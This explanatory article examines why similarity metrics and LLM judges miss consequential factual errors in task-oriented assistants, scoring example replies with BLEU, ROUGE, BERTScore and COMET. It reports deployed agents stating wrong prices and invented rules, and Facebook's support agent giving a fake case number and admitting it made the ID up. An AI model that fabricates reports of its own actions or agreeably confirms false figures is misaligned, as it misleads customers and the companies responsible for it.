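# Why similarity and preference scores miss consequential factual errors in task-oriented assistants

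## Consequential errors and the scores meant to catch them

A task-oriented assistant is a conversational system that helps someone complete a specific task, such as booking a flight, getting a refund or finding out what a subscription costs. Companies increasingly use large language models to build these assistants for their customers. Developers compare versions of an assistant using scores that estimate how good its replies are. Many of these scores come from machine translation and open-ended chat, where one wrong word rarely ruins the output as it can in a reply about someone's account.

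In July 2026, the AI agent of Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, confirmed an incorrect price increase to a customer. Co-founder Simon Griffiths had emailed subscribers that prices would go up by "a few dollars", but a separate email told one customer that the price would change from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24 rolls. The 24 was a typo and should have been 48. When the customer queried the increase, the agent confirmed it and apologised for "unclear messaging". The company later shut the agent down and sent the customer a correction. Mitchell (2026) retells the story in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, drawing on SmartCompany, the business news site that broke it.

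*Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, an article on the customer experience trade site CXM, quotes the agent's key sentence. The agent told the customer that the subscription "will indeed be changing" and that $69.50 would now buy 24 rolls, where $66.00 had bought 48. The only wrong number was the 24, which should have been 48. The price per roll actually rose from $1.38 to $1.45, about 5%, but the agent's figures put the new price at $2.90.

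The reply also matched the company's own email, which contained the same mistake, so a checker that compared the two would have passed it. Only the company's billing record could show that 24 was wrong. CXM attributes the reply to an agent that tends to agree rather than express uncertainty. That is a guess, since the spokesperson it quotes mentioned only a "root cause" that the company had corrected.

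### What makes an error consequential

A consequential factual error is a false statement that causes a loss to someone who acts on it. The loss may be money, a missed deadline, an unclaimed right, or days spent waiting for a reply that never comes.

The condition "who acts on it" is hypothetical, so an error can be consequential even if it harms no one. By CXM's account, the toilet paper case did no lasting damage because the company caught the mistake quickly. The reply was still a consequential error, because a customer who believed it might have cancelled a subscription worth keeping, or ordered a second delivery to make up the difference and ended up with 96 rolls for $139. Anyone testing an assistant before launch has to count such errors even though no customer has been harmed yet.

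Several other faults look similar in an evaluation but do the user little or no harm. A reply can differ from the reference (a correct reply written in advance for comparison) in nearly every word and still be true. A reply can also include an unsupported but harmless detail, such as a claim that many customers have been asking the same question.

Other failures are only bad style. Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, brought up its "mother" unprompted in conversations with shoppers after an attempt to make it more personable. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of deeper problems with the rollout, which may be right, but the chatter itself wastes only a few seconds of a shopper's time. A rater would mark it down at once, yet might well give full marks to a courteous reply that states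 the wrong price.

A failed action that the assistant reports honestly is a separate case. If an assistant cannot open a support ticket and tells the user so, a measure of task success should record a failure, but the user knows that no ticket was opened and can phone support instead.

### Values, rules and reports of action

The simplest consequential errors are wrong values, such as an incorrect price, date, quantity or balance. In the week of Black Friday 2026, an ecommerce agency called Keetrax asked five AI assistants for deals, as a shopper would, and checked the answers against the shops' websites. *Warning AI might send you specials that don't exist* (Edmunds, 2026) reports that 12 of the 58 deals Keetrax could check did not match. Google AI Mode quoted $79 for an air fryer that the New Zealand retailer Briscoes was selling for $299.99. Gemini quoted $99 for another, from an offer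 that had ended, when the price was $379.99. These were general-purpose assistants, not shops' own agents, and 58 is a small sample, so the error rate of one in five does not carry over to company assistants. The form of the errors probably does carry over. The product and the shop were real, and only the price was wrong, by a factor of nearly four in both cases.

An assistant can also misstate the company policies it must follow, or make a promise the company will not keep. In April 2025, the support bot for the coding tool Cursor told users that running the software on more than one device broke a security rule. No such rule existed, and a co-founder had to correct the claim publicly.

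The best-documented case of a wrong rule dates from November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The same reply linked to a page with the airline's real rule, which allowed no claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied within the week, but the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

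A false promise can have more serious consequences. Sarnowski (2026), in *Was a Raleigh tenant evicted*, reports that a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed her apartment complex $3,934 in rent and received an email from the complex saying that "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works". She received an eviction notice on November 16 and had to leave on November 19. By her account, the leasing office then told her that an AI agent had sent the email and granted the extension by mistake. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, adds that she thought someone in the office had written the emails, partly because they also expressed sympathy about a hole in her bathroom ceiling. The local broadcaster WRAL saw the emails, but the rest is largely her side of the story, and she has gone to court to reverse the eviction. The promise was worthless, but how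 much of her loss it caused is arguable, because she was already behind on the rent when the email came.

The remaining kind of error is a false report that the assistant has done something. In April 2026 Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video creator, spent days trying to get Facebook's AI support agent to change the name on his page. When he asked whether it was really escalating his request to a human, it said it was and gave him a case number. No ticket existed. After he challenged it, the agent replied, in a message Mitchell quotes, "I generated a fake case ID to play along and provide a response." A reader can check a wrong price against a price list, but a made-up case number looks exactly like a real one and can only be checked in the ticketing system.

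All of these cases reached the press because they were striking, so they give no idea of how often company assistants make such errors.

### Hard cases

Suppose an assistant quotes a price that is wrong by one cent. The error is consequential under the definition because the statement is false and someone who acts on it loses a cent. That classification seems right, even though the loss is small. How heavily the error should count is a separate question, which severity weights (penalty points that increase with the seriousness of the error) are meant to address.

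Small numerical errors are also easy to miss, even in careful prose. The Moffatt decision lists the two fares as $794.98 and $845.38 but gives the total as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36. It also contains a $10 error in the sum for one of the discounted fares. Both errors reduce the award, which is $20 too low by the tribunal's own figures.

A wrong date is not a consequential error if the user is bound to notice it and cannot act on it, as with a refund due on 31 November. The user just has to send one more message. This exemption must stay narrow, because noticing an error doesn't always get it corrected. The toilet paper customer noticed the wrong number, asked about it, and got the same number back with an apology. The exemption also applies only when the message itself reveals the error, not when the truth merely appears on another page. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found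 the correct rule elsewhere on its site, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another.

An error in the customer's favour can still cause a loss, which falls on the company if it honours the mistaken offer and on the customer who relied on it if the company refuses. The definition therefore refers to a loss to "someone" and not to the customer. Moffatt's refund, the rent extension and the $79 air fryer were all errors of this kind. A borderline case, which Mitchell mentions in passing, is the man who tricked a car dealership's bot into agreeing to sell him a Chevrolet for $1. He knew that the price was absurd and did not rely on the offer, so only the dealership could lose money, and only if somebody could hold it to the deal.

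The definition excludes omissions, although a reply that never mentions a cancellation fee can hurt a customer as much as one that denies the fee exists, and consumer law often treats the two alike. A tester can check a false statement against a record, but deciding what a reply should have mentioned takes judgement. Mixing the two would make it harder to tell whether a score can detect plain falsehoods at all.

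### Who answers for the statement

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that reasonable reliance on it had led to damages. Reliance and damages resemble the definition above, except that a tribunal requires a loss that has already happened.

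The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since taken the same line in its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another firm built the agent. The business must answer queries about prices, products and rights accurately, and a breach of consumer law can cost it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

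New Zealand's Commerce Commission followed with guidance on 18 November 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) quotes its deputy chair, Anne Callinan: "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility." The guidance applies the existing Fair Trading Act of 1986 to chatbot answers, among other things. A business can face a penalty of up to $600,000 for each breach of the Act. In Australia, where Who Gives A Crap is based, the law firm Lander & Rogers warns of similar legal risk, particularly where a chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds and returns.

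The CMA also suggests evaluating an agent's performance before deployment, and *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers* (Strydom, 2026) notes that the Commission recommends testing chatbots regularly. A business that follows this advice has to choose what to measure.

### The scores, and four replies to try them on

A similarity score measures how close a reply is to a reference. The oldest kind in common use, the word-overlap score, counts the words and short phrases the two share. A learned metric uses a neural network, often one trained on human ratings, so a reply can score well with different words if the meaning is close.

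Other scores come from people. To give a Likert rating, a person rates a reply on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. To give a preference, a person picks the better of two replies, without saying why or by how much. Since people are slow and expensive, developers often replace them with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare replies or whole conversations.

A similarity score is computed against a reference that contains the right number. A human rater or an LLM judge often sees only the conversation, which in the toilet paper case included an official email with the number 24 in it. Unless the rater or judge also has the billing record, the false number looks like the confirmed one.

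Four short replies, adapted from the Who Gives A Crap case, make it possible to put the same question to every score.

| Reply | Text | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "Your subscription will change from 48 rolls at $66.00 to 48 rolls at $69.50." | Yes |
| Wrong reply | "Your subscription will change from 48 rolls at $66.00 to 24 rolls at $69.50." | No |
| Harmless variant | "Your subscription will move from 48 rolls at $66.00 to 48 rolls at $69.50." | Yes |
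| Correct paraphrase | "You will now pay $69.50 instead of $66.00 for the same 48 rolls." | Yes |

The wrong reply differs from the reference, which the agent sent, by one word out of fourteen. The two form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ in one controlled respect. The harmless variant also forms a minimal pair with the reference by changing one word, but that change does not harm the customer. The paraphrase changes most of the sentence and is arguably the clearest of the four replies.

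The reference, the variant and the paraphrase are equally useful to the customer. The wrong reply is worse than no reply, because it removes the doubt that made the customer write in. A suitable metric would therefore give the three true replies similar scores and the wrong one a much lower score.

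## Word-overlap scores

The best-known word-overlap score is BLEU, which researchers at IBM developed for machine translation. Its central idea is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*). The human translations, called references, need to be written only once, and a computer can then score each new system in seconds. Researchers who build task-oriented assistants adopted BLEU and used a human agent's reply as the reference.

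### How BLEU and ROUGE-1 work

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it calculates a precision pₙ, the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A rule called clipping limits the credit for an n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference. For example, the reference about the toilet paper subscription contains "rolls" twice, so a reply that repeats "rolls" four times has a single-word precision of 2/4 with clipping and 4/4 without it.

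The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP) for replies that are too short. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the compact form:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the reply has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. The fragment "Your subscription will change from 48 rolls" has perfect precisions but only 7 of the reference's 14 words, so its BLEU is e^(−1), or about 0.37. Researchers normally compute BLEU for a whole test set, adding up the counts from all the replies before they divide. Many also multiply the result by 100.

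ROUGE is a family of scores from research on text summarisation. Its simplest member, ROUGE-1, uses single words only. If m is the clipped number of words that the reply and the reference share, then:

precision P = m/c, recall R = m/r, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2m/(c + r)

ROUGE-1 ignores word order completely.

### The example replies, scored

The calculations below split each reply on spaces and drop the final full stop. The wrong reply, which gives 24 rolls instead of the correct 48, shares 13 of its 14 words with the reference. Because of the "24", two of its 13 word pairs, three of its 12 three-word runs and four of its 11 four-word runs also fail to match. The precisions are therefore 13/14, 11/13, 9/12 and 7/11, and their product is 0.375. BLEU is the fourth root of that product multiplied by the brevity penalty, which is 1 here, so the score is about 0.78.

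The harmless variant replaces "change" with "move". Both "change" and "24" have at least three neighbours on each side, so replacing either one changes the same number of n-grams. The two variants therefore have the same four precisions and the same score.

The correct paraphrase shares five words with the reference ("will", "48", "rolls" and the two prices) and one word pair, "48 rolls". It shares no three-word run, so p₃ is zero and so is the whole product. Evaluators who score single sentences often avoid such zeros by adjusting the counts slightly, which is called smoothing. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for n above 1. This raises the paraphrase's score to 0.13 and the wrong reply's score to 0.80.

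The same reference yields two more false replies. One swaps the old and new prices, so the subscription appears to be getting cheaper. The other gives the new price as $695.00.

| Reply | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong reply (24 rolls) | No | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Harmless variant | Yes | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Correct paraphrase | Yes | 0 | 0.37 |
| Prices swapped | No | 0.86 | 1.00 |
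| New price $695.00 | No | 0.92 | 0.93 |

A developer who chose replies by BLEU score would pick any of the three false replies over the paraphrase, and the reply with the tenfold price over the harmless variant.

### Why the cost of an error drops out

Word-overlap scores produce these results because they count every word alike, whether it is a price or a verb. A reply that matches the reference except for one wrong word, such as the price, will therefore score higher than a correct reply that rewords most of the sentence, however harmful the error is.

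BLEU does penalize some wrong words more than others, depending on their position in the sentence. A wrong word in the middle can prevent up to ten n-grams from matching, whereas a wrong last word prevents only four. The $695.00 reply scores so well because the price comes last, as it often does in English sentences about money.

Pooling the counts over a test set further reduces the error's effect on the score. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies as long as the example. Of these, 900 match the reference exactly, and the other 100 each have one wrong number mid-sentence. BLEU for the whole set is 0.98 out of 1, even though one customer in ten received a false number.

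Word-overlap scores fall when a number is wrong, but they can fall just as far when a change is harmless. In work on machine translation, Amrhein and Sennrich found that BLEU and a related score, chrF++, react more to changed numbers than to changed nouns. But a lower score shows only that the wording has changed. The wrong reply and the harmless variant both score 0.22 below a perfect score, so no threshold can reject one and accept the other.

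Some related scores give more weight to rarer words, on the view that they carry more information. But a word's rarity is a poor guide to how much harm an error in it would do. Numbers such as 24 and 48 are common in a shop's messages, while a rarer word may well be an adjective that could be changed without harm.

Adding the paraphrase to the reference set would raise its score to 1.00, but the wrong reply would still score 0.78, and the next unforeseen correct wording would still score too low. BLEU allows several references, but dialogue benchmarks often supply only one, even though a question to an assistant probably has more acceptable answers than a sentence has acceptable translations.

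Another possible repair is to check the important words separately. Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU beside a second metric, NEE, partly because names matter to the tasks people use translations for. Human annotators marked the names in the reference, and a program looked for exact matches in the translation. The same idea suits prices and dates, but NEE would miss the error in the wrong reply even if annotators had marked every number. It uses a list of unique items, and the reply still contains "48" (as the old quantity) and both correct prices. A useful check has to establish that 48 is the new quantity as well as the old one.

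### Placeholders instead of prices

Most wrong values cannot affect BLEU scores on MultiWOZ, a widely used benchmark for task-oriented assistants. It contains about 10,000 conversations in which crowd workers played both the user and the assistant, arranging things like trains, hotels and restaurants. Before computing BLEU, researchers delexicalise the replies, replacing specific values with placeholders. A reply offering a train that leaves Cambridge at 13:01 and costs 75.10 pounds becomes something like "TRAIN will leave PLACE at TIME and cost PRICE".

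Delexicalisation turns both the reference and the wrong reply in the toilet paper example into "Your subscription will change from COUNT rolls at PRICE to COUNT rolls at PRICE". The two are now identical, so the wrong reply scores 1.00. The harmless variant still scores 0.78 because it uses "move" instead of "change", and placeholders replace only values.

Researchers did this because many of the systems wrote a sentence with gaps and left separate code to fill in the values from a database. They could then study the wording without penalising it for a wrong venue name. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) describes BLEU as a measure of fluency in this benchmark. Two other scores, the Inform and Success rates, measure performance on the task itself, but researchers compute those from placeholders too.

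Leaving the values to a separate step only works if someone also checks the finished sentence. Of the 12 systems whose source code Nekvinda and Dušek could inspect, only four included scripts for putting the values back. Of the 13 systems they compared, seven had original papers that reported only BLEU, Inform and Success. When an assistant writes prices itself, as a large language model can, a wrong price is the assistant's own error rather than a fault in a separate filling step, and a delexicalised score would hide it completely.

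The placeholders also made the scores hard to compare. Nekvinda and Dušek found five styles of delexicalisation among the 13 systems. In one example, a reply says that a gallery's entrance fee is "free". Some styles replace that word with a placeholder and others keep it, so a false claim of free entry could affect BLEU only under the styles that keep it. Changing the style moved a system's BLEU by up to about two points and altered the ranking of the systems. In the idealised test set above, a false number in every tenth reply changed BLEU by about as much.

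### How the scores compare with human ratings

BLEU earned its reputation from comparisons with human ratings. Papineni and colleagues had 20 judges rate Chinese-to-English translations by three machines and two humans. BLEU's scores had a 0.99 correlation with the ratings from judges who spoke only English, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That figure is based on the five translators' overall scores, so it doesn't show how well BLEU rates individual sentences.

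*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) compared 21 automatic metrics, many of them word-overlap scores, with human ratings of single sentences. (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by computer.) The 2,460 sentences came from three systems that wrote about restaurants and hotels for spoken assistants. Three crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality, with the facts it was supposed to convey in front of them.

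None of the metrics correlated even moderately with the human ratings. The best correlation for a word-based metric was 0.30, from a version of BLEU that uses single words, for one system on one dataset. Word-based metrics correctly predicted which of two outputs people had rated higher, with ties allowed, 31% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores.

The metrics did poorly partly because they gave good rewordings low scores. Compared with the reference "the donatello has internet", an output saying that there was a hotel with internet access called the Donatello got an average overlap score of 1.4 on the six-point scale, while people gave it a 6. More references did not obviously help, since the metrics did best on the dataset with two references per item and worse on the two datasets that averaged more than five.

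Novikova and colleagues did find uses for the metrics. Averaged over whole systems, the word-based scores ranked the systems in the same order as human ratings of informativeness. The metrics were also better at picking out very poor outputs, such as one that repeated "i but i". Both uses help when a system often produces broken sentences, as systems did in 2017, but they help much less with a fluent assistant that occasionally misquotes a price. The false replies in the table above read well and overlap heavily with the reference, and Novikova and colleagues warn that average scores "do not identify worst-case scenarios".

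The study also measured how well the metrics agreed with human ratings, so even a stronger correlation would not have shown whether they catch consequential errors. Fewer than 7% of the outputs received low ratings, and raters were asked about useful information and good English, but not about the possible consequences of a mistake.

### How widely researchers still use them

Nine years later, researchers still use these scores. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used at least one automatic metric. BLEU was still the most common automatic metric in dialogue generation, which includes open-ended chat as well as task-oriented assistants, and ROUGE was among the dominant ones in summarisation.

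LLM judges have become common alongside word-overlap scores. They appeared in less than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. These figures are approximate because the extraction sometimes counted papers that human annotators would have left out. They also cover only published research, so they don't directly show how companies test their own assistants.

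Habit seems to explain much of BLEU's persistence. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and trace part of it to older datasets with one reference per item, which make overlap scores easy to compute. In the 50 papers they sampled and read by hand, only 12% of the mentions of BLEU included what it was supposed to measure, and the answer varied, with coherence given in one place and relevance in another. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern in 110 papers from 2023. BLEU and ROUGE were the most used metrics, and the papers gave no rationale for 77% of all metric uses. The survey also cites earlier research that found automatic metrics fail to capture incorrect names and numbers.

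BLEU is becoming less common in machine translation, the field it came from. Yang and colleagues found it in 88.6% of translation papers in 2020 and 61.8% in 2025. By then, 39% used COMET, a learned metric.

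## Learned similarity metrics

Learned metrics such as COMET can give credit for a good rewording that BLEU scores low. Their neural networks turn each word into a vector of hundreds of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. But 24 and 48 also appear in similar sentences, so a reply that confuses them gets credit too.

### How BERTScore matches words

BERTScore compares two texts token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A pretrained network computes a vector for every token in each text. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so the two 48s in the reference reply get slightly different vectors. BERTScore measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

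For each token in the reply, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the reference. The average of these best similarities is the precision P. The same procedure in the other direction, from the reference to the reply, gives the recall R. If the reply has c tokens with vectors xᵢ and the reference has r tokens with vectors yⱼ, then:

P = (1/c) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

R = (1/r) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

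F1 combines precision and recall as it does in ROUGE-1. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the metric of the same name, recommends F1 as the most reliable of the three measures for machine translation.

A single wrong number can lower these averages very little. Suppose, for simplicity, that every word in the wrong reply about the toilet paper is one token, that its 13 correct words match perfectly, and that the vectors of 24 and 48 have a cosine of 0.9. The precision is then (13 + 0.9)/14, or 0.993. Even a cosine of 0 would only lower it to 0.93, the reply's ROUGE-1 score. The recall may fall even less, because several tokens in the reference can match the same token in the reply. The second 48 in the reference can match the 48 that the wrong reply still gives as the old quantity. The correct paraphrase could reach 0.993 only if nearly all its words had almost identical counterparts in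 the reference.

In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" with the same sentence about a 20% increase and got a BERTScore of 0.97. They also found that "Revenue increased by 4%" scored as more similar to "Revenue increased by 40%" (0.976) than to "Revenue increased by 3.56%" (0.964). They attribute this to the software splitting 3.56 into separate tokens, while 4 matches 40 well because the two share a digit.

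To test this more widely, Huang and colleagues changed numbers in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. The variant with the closest number scored higher than the one with the most distant number in 92% of cases when the changes were random, and in 83% when they followed rules such as adding a zero or shifting a date. A network trained on financial text did about as well. When they compared changes across different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes dropped to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. That last test is harsh because it ranks changes by absolute size, so a change from $1,000 to $1,010 counts as bigger than one from $1 to $5, a ranking few readers would agree with.

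To check a customer-service reply, a score only has to fall sharply whenever the reply gives the customer a wrong number. It doesn't have to place 40 further from 4 than 3.56 is.

### How COMET predicts human scores

BERTScore combines its similarities by a fixed rule, whereas COMET uses a rule learned from human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) designed COMET for machine translation. It takes the source sentence, the machine's translation and a human reference as input. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes how it computes a score. A multilingual network first computes a vector for every token in each text. A pooling layer then combines each text's token vectors into one vector, and a smaller network computes the score from the resulting vectors.

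Training uses regression, which adjusts the model until its output comes close to the scores that people gave to earlier translations. Rei and colleagues trained separate versions on three kinds of human judgement: direct assessment, in which annotators rate a translation from 0 to 100; the amount of editing a person needed to correct the translation; and MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators mark individual errors and how serious they are.

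A wrong number therefore lowers the score only if the vector that pools all the words still reflects the difference between 24 and 48, and the final network has learned from its training data to give such a difference a lower score.

Training on human scores also has odd side effects. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German training examples, and the average score for the same English–German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A file of empty lines, which should have scored 0, averaged 0.335 for English to German, against 0.837 for a real system, probably because the training data contained no empty translations. Russian text submitted as a translation into Ukrainian scored 0.807, only slightly less than actual Ukrainian, which scored 0.832.

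Researchers have closely tested how the translation metric COMET handles wrong numbers, and the results are relevant to any score that a neural network has learned from human ratings. A company has little reason to run COMET on its assistant's replies, since the metric takes a source sentence in another language as input.

### Detection and penalty size

A metric detects an error if it scores the wrong text lower than the right one, by any margin. The size of the penalty also matters, because harmless differences between the texts can obscure a tiny one. Penalty size is how far the score falls for the error compared with how far it falls for harmless changes.

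*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 translation metrics on about 31,000 examples, made by altering English translations of sentences from ten languages in 35 ways. Almost every altered text differs from its original in only one respect. In one, for example, a Chinese consulate opens in 1997 instead of 1979. The paper classes wrong numbers and names as critical errors, and slips such as a repeated word as minor ones.

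The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a metric scored the altered translation lower. COMET-QE is a version of COMET that compares the translation with the source and needs no reference. Prism uses a neural network to score how plausible the translation is as a paraphrase of the reference.

| Metric | Wrong number | Wrong name | Last word repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 89.0 | 90.5 | 93.2 |
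| BERTScore | 98.9 | 99.1 | 97.5 |
| Prism | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| COMET | 80.4 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| COMET-QE | 53.2 | 85.4 | 99.1 |

COMET missed one wrong number in five but almost never missed repeated words at the end of a sentence. It did far better than BLEU over all 35 kinds of change (94.8% against 78.7%), so choosing by the overall figure alone would have meant choosing the metric that was worse at detecting wrong numbers. COMET-QE, which doesn't use a reference, did little better than chance on numbers, which is discouraging for monitoring an assistant in live use, where no reference exists.

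BERTScore and Prism passed the detection test easily. To measure penalty size, Karpinska and colleagues divided the fall in score caused by a change by the fall caused by deleting the whole translation:

z = (score of original − score of altered text) / (score of original − score of empty text)

BERTScore detected nearly every wrong number, but writing the sentence in lower case reduced a translation's score over seven times as much as a wrong number did. A wrong number had a z of 0.044, compared with 0.26 for spaces around the punctuation and 0.33 for lower case. With averages like these, a correct reply typed in lower case would score below the polished reply that promises 24 rolls.

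The other learned metrics had a similar problem. Their z ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 for wrong numbers and from 0.086 to 0.72 for repeating the last word four times. Karpinska and colleagues call this ratio a rough estimate because it depends on how a metric scores an empty text. This dependence makes comparisons between metrics unreliable, but it matters much less when comparing two changes under the same metric.

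### Choosing translations by their COMET score

Real replies seldom form minimal pairs, because two answers to the same customer usually differ in length and wording as well as in any facts they get wrong. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) created the same situation in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* by using metrics to choose among many different translations of a sentence.

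A translation model assigns probabilities to possible translations, and the usual software, called beam search, looks for one with a high probability. Minimum Bayes risk decoding looks for a translation that resembles the other plausible ones. Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 random translations of each sentence from a model. Nobody knows which of them is best, so each served both as a candidate and as a stand-in reference for the rest. A metric u compared every candidate h with all the samples h′, given the source sentence x, and the candidate with the highest average score won:

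chosen translation = the h with the largest value of (1/100) × Σ u(x, h, h′)

The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from a bad choice, which is low for a translation close to most of the alternatives. Because the method chooses a translation solely by its score on the metric, it exposes the kinds of error that the metric misses. If most of the samples contain the right year, a translation with the wrong year can win only if the metric hardly penalises the difference.

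Amrhein and Sennrich noticed factual errors when they read translations chosen with COMET, a learned metric. One German sentence was about a musician called Green who left a band in 1970. The translation chosen with chrF++, a score based on shared characters and words, kept the year, but the one chosen with COMET changed it to 1980.

They then counted such errors in about 2,000 news sentences, half translated from German to English and half from English to German. A program flagged numbers that did not match the source, and the researchers checked the flagged cases by hand to remove false alarms, such as "3 pm" translated as "15:00". Genuine errors made up 4.4% of all numbers when BLEU was used to choose the translations and 4.6% with chrF++. The figure was 7.2% with a COMET model trained on direct assessments and 16.6%, nearly four times as high as with BLEU, with a COMET model trained on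 experts' MQM annotations. The MQM-trained model is the same one that missed a fifth of the wrong numbers in DEMETR.

In an earlier, more reassuring test, the organisers of a 2021 shared task on translation metrics swapped numbers in correct translations, and COMET mostly scored the correct version higher. Amrhein and Sennrich don't dispute the result, but they reply that a developer will seldom have a perfect translation and a copy of it with one wrong number. More often the candidates have various faults, and a good metric should rank them by how serious those faults are.

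They therefore also measured how much each kind of error lowered the score, using the COMET model trained on direct assessments. They made one change to a correct translation and recalculated its average score against the same 100 samples. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Many of the noun changes were only typos. In German-to-English translation, adding a stray letter to a noun lowered the score by 0.255, while replacing an entire number lowered it by 0.064.

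Amrhein and Sennrich also had a second, equally correct human translation of each sentence. Its COMET score differed from the first translation's by 0.111 on average, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. An acceptable rewording therefore changed the score about three times as much as a false number did.

COMET's designers did not intend it to compare random samples with one another. When Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the measurement with human references, the penalties rose to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. COMET was more sensitive when used as intended, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number.

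Another limit on the finding is that beam search produced fewer wrong numbers than any of the choosers, so the weakness may do less harm when the translations are already good. Still, in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found error rates as high as 20% when Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, translated numbers with units such as "million" and "billion" between Chinese and English.

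### Tests of newer metrics

The COMET models in both studies date from 2021 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on xCOMET or MetricX, two newer learned metrics, so it is unknown whether they penalise a wrong number heavily enough.

Tests of other errors give mixed, indirect evidence. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) finds that xCOMET and MetricX-24 reliably detect mistranslated words, while BLEU and the older COMET models do not. None of the metrics in the study reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title or rank, and the paper does not report results for wrong numbers. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) found that the largest version of xCOMET located 33.5% of the passages that experts had marked as serious errors in English–Russian translations, compared with 65.3% for another expert.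 That figure covers serious errors of every kind, so the rate for wrong numbers could be much higher or lower.

The closest thing to a recent test of number errors uses an older metric, a 2022 COMETKiwi model that scores a translation without a reference. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) tests this model and five general-purpose embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. Two translation experts introduced single errors into correct Greek translations of English sentences, giving 1,850 pairs. The score for each embedding model was the cosine between the English and Greek vectors.

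COMETKiwi was the best overall, ranking the correct translation higher in 94.5% of pairs, against 89.3% for the best embedding model. But it did worse than the embedding models on numbers and dates. It ranked 89% of the number pairs correctly, against 97% to 99% for the embedding models. On dates and times it ranked 72% correctly, against 93% to 100%, although that test had only 75 pairs.

COMETKiwi's penalties for these errors were also tiny. On average, a wrong name lowered its score by 0.113, a wrong number by 0.015, and a wrong date or time by only 0.003. Yet the date may well be the most important part of the message for someone with a flight to catch or a refund deadline to meet.

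High detection rates on minimal pairs are also weak evidence that a metric will catch errors in texts that differ more freely. BERTScore detected 98.9% of the wrong numbers in DEMETR, where everything else in the sentence stayed the same. *MedMeta* (2026) used BERTScore on medical conclusions that six language models had written, some from sound evidence and some from evidence altered to support the opposite. For five of the six models, the false conclusions scored as high as the sound ones or slightly higher, and the differences for all six were small enough to be noise.

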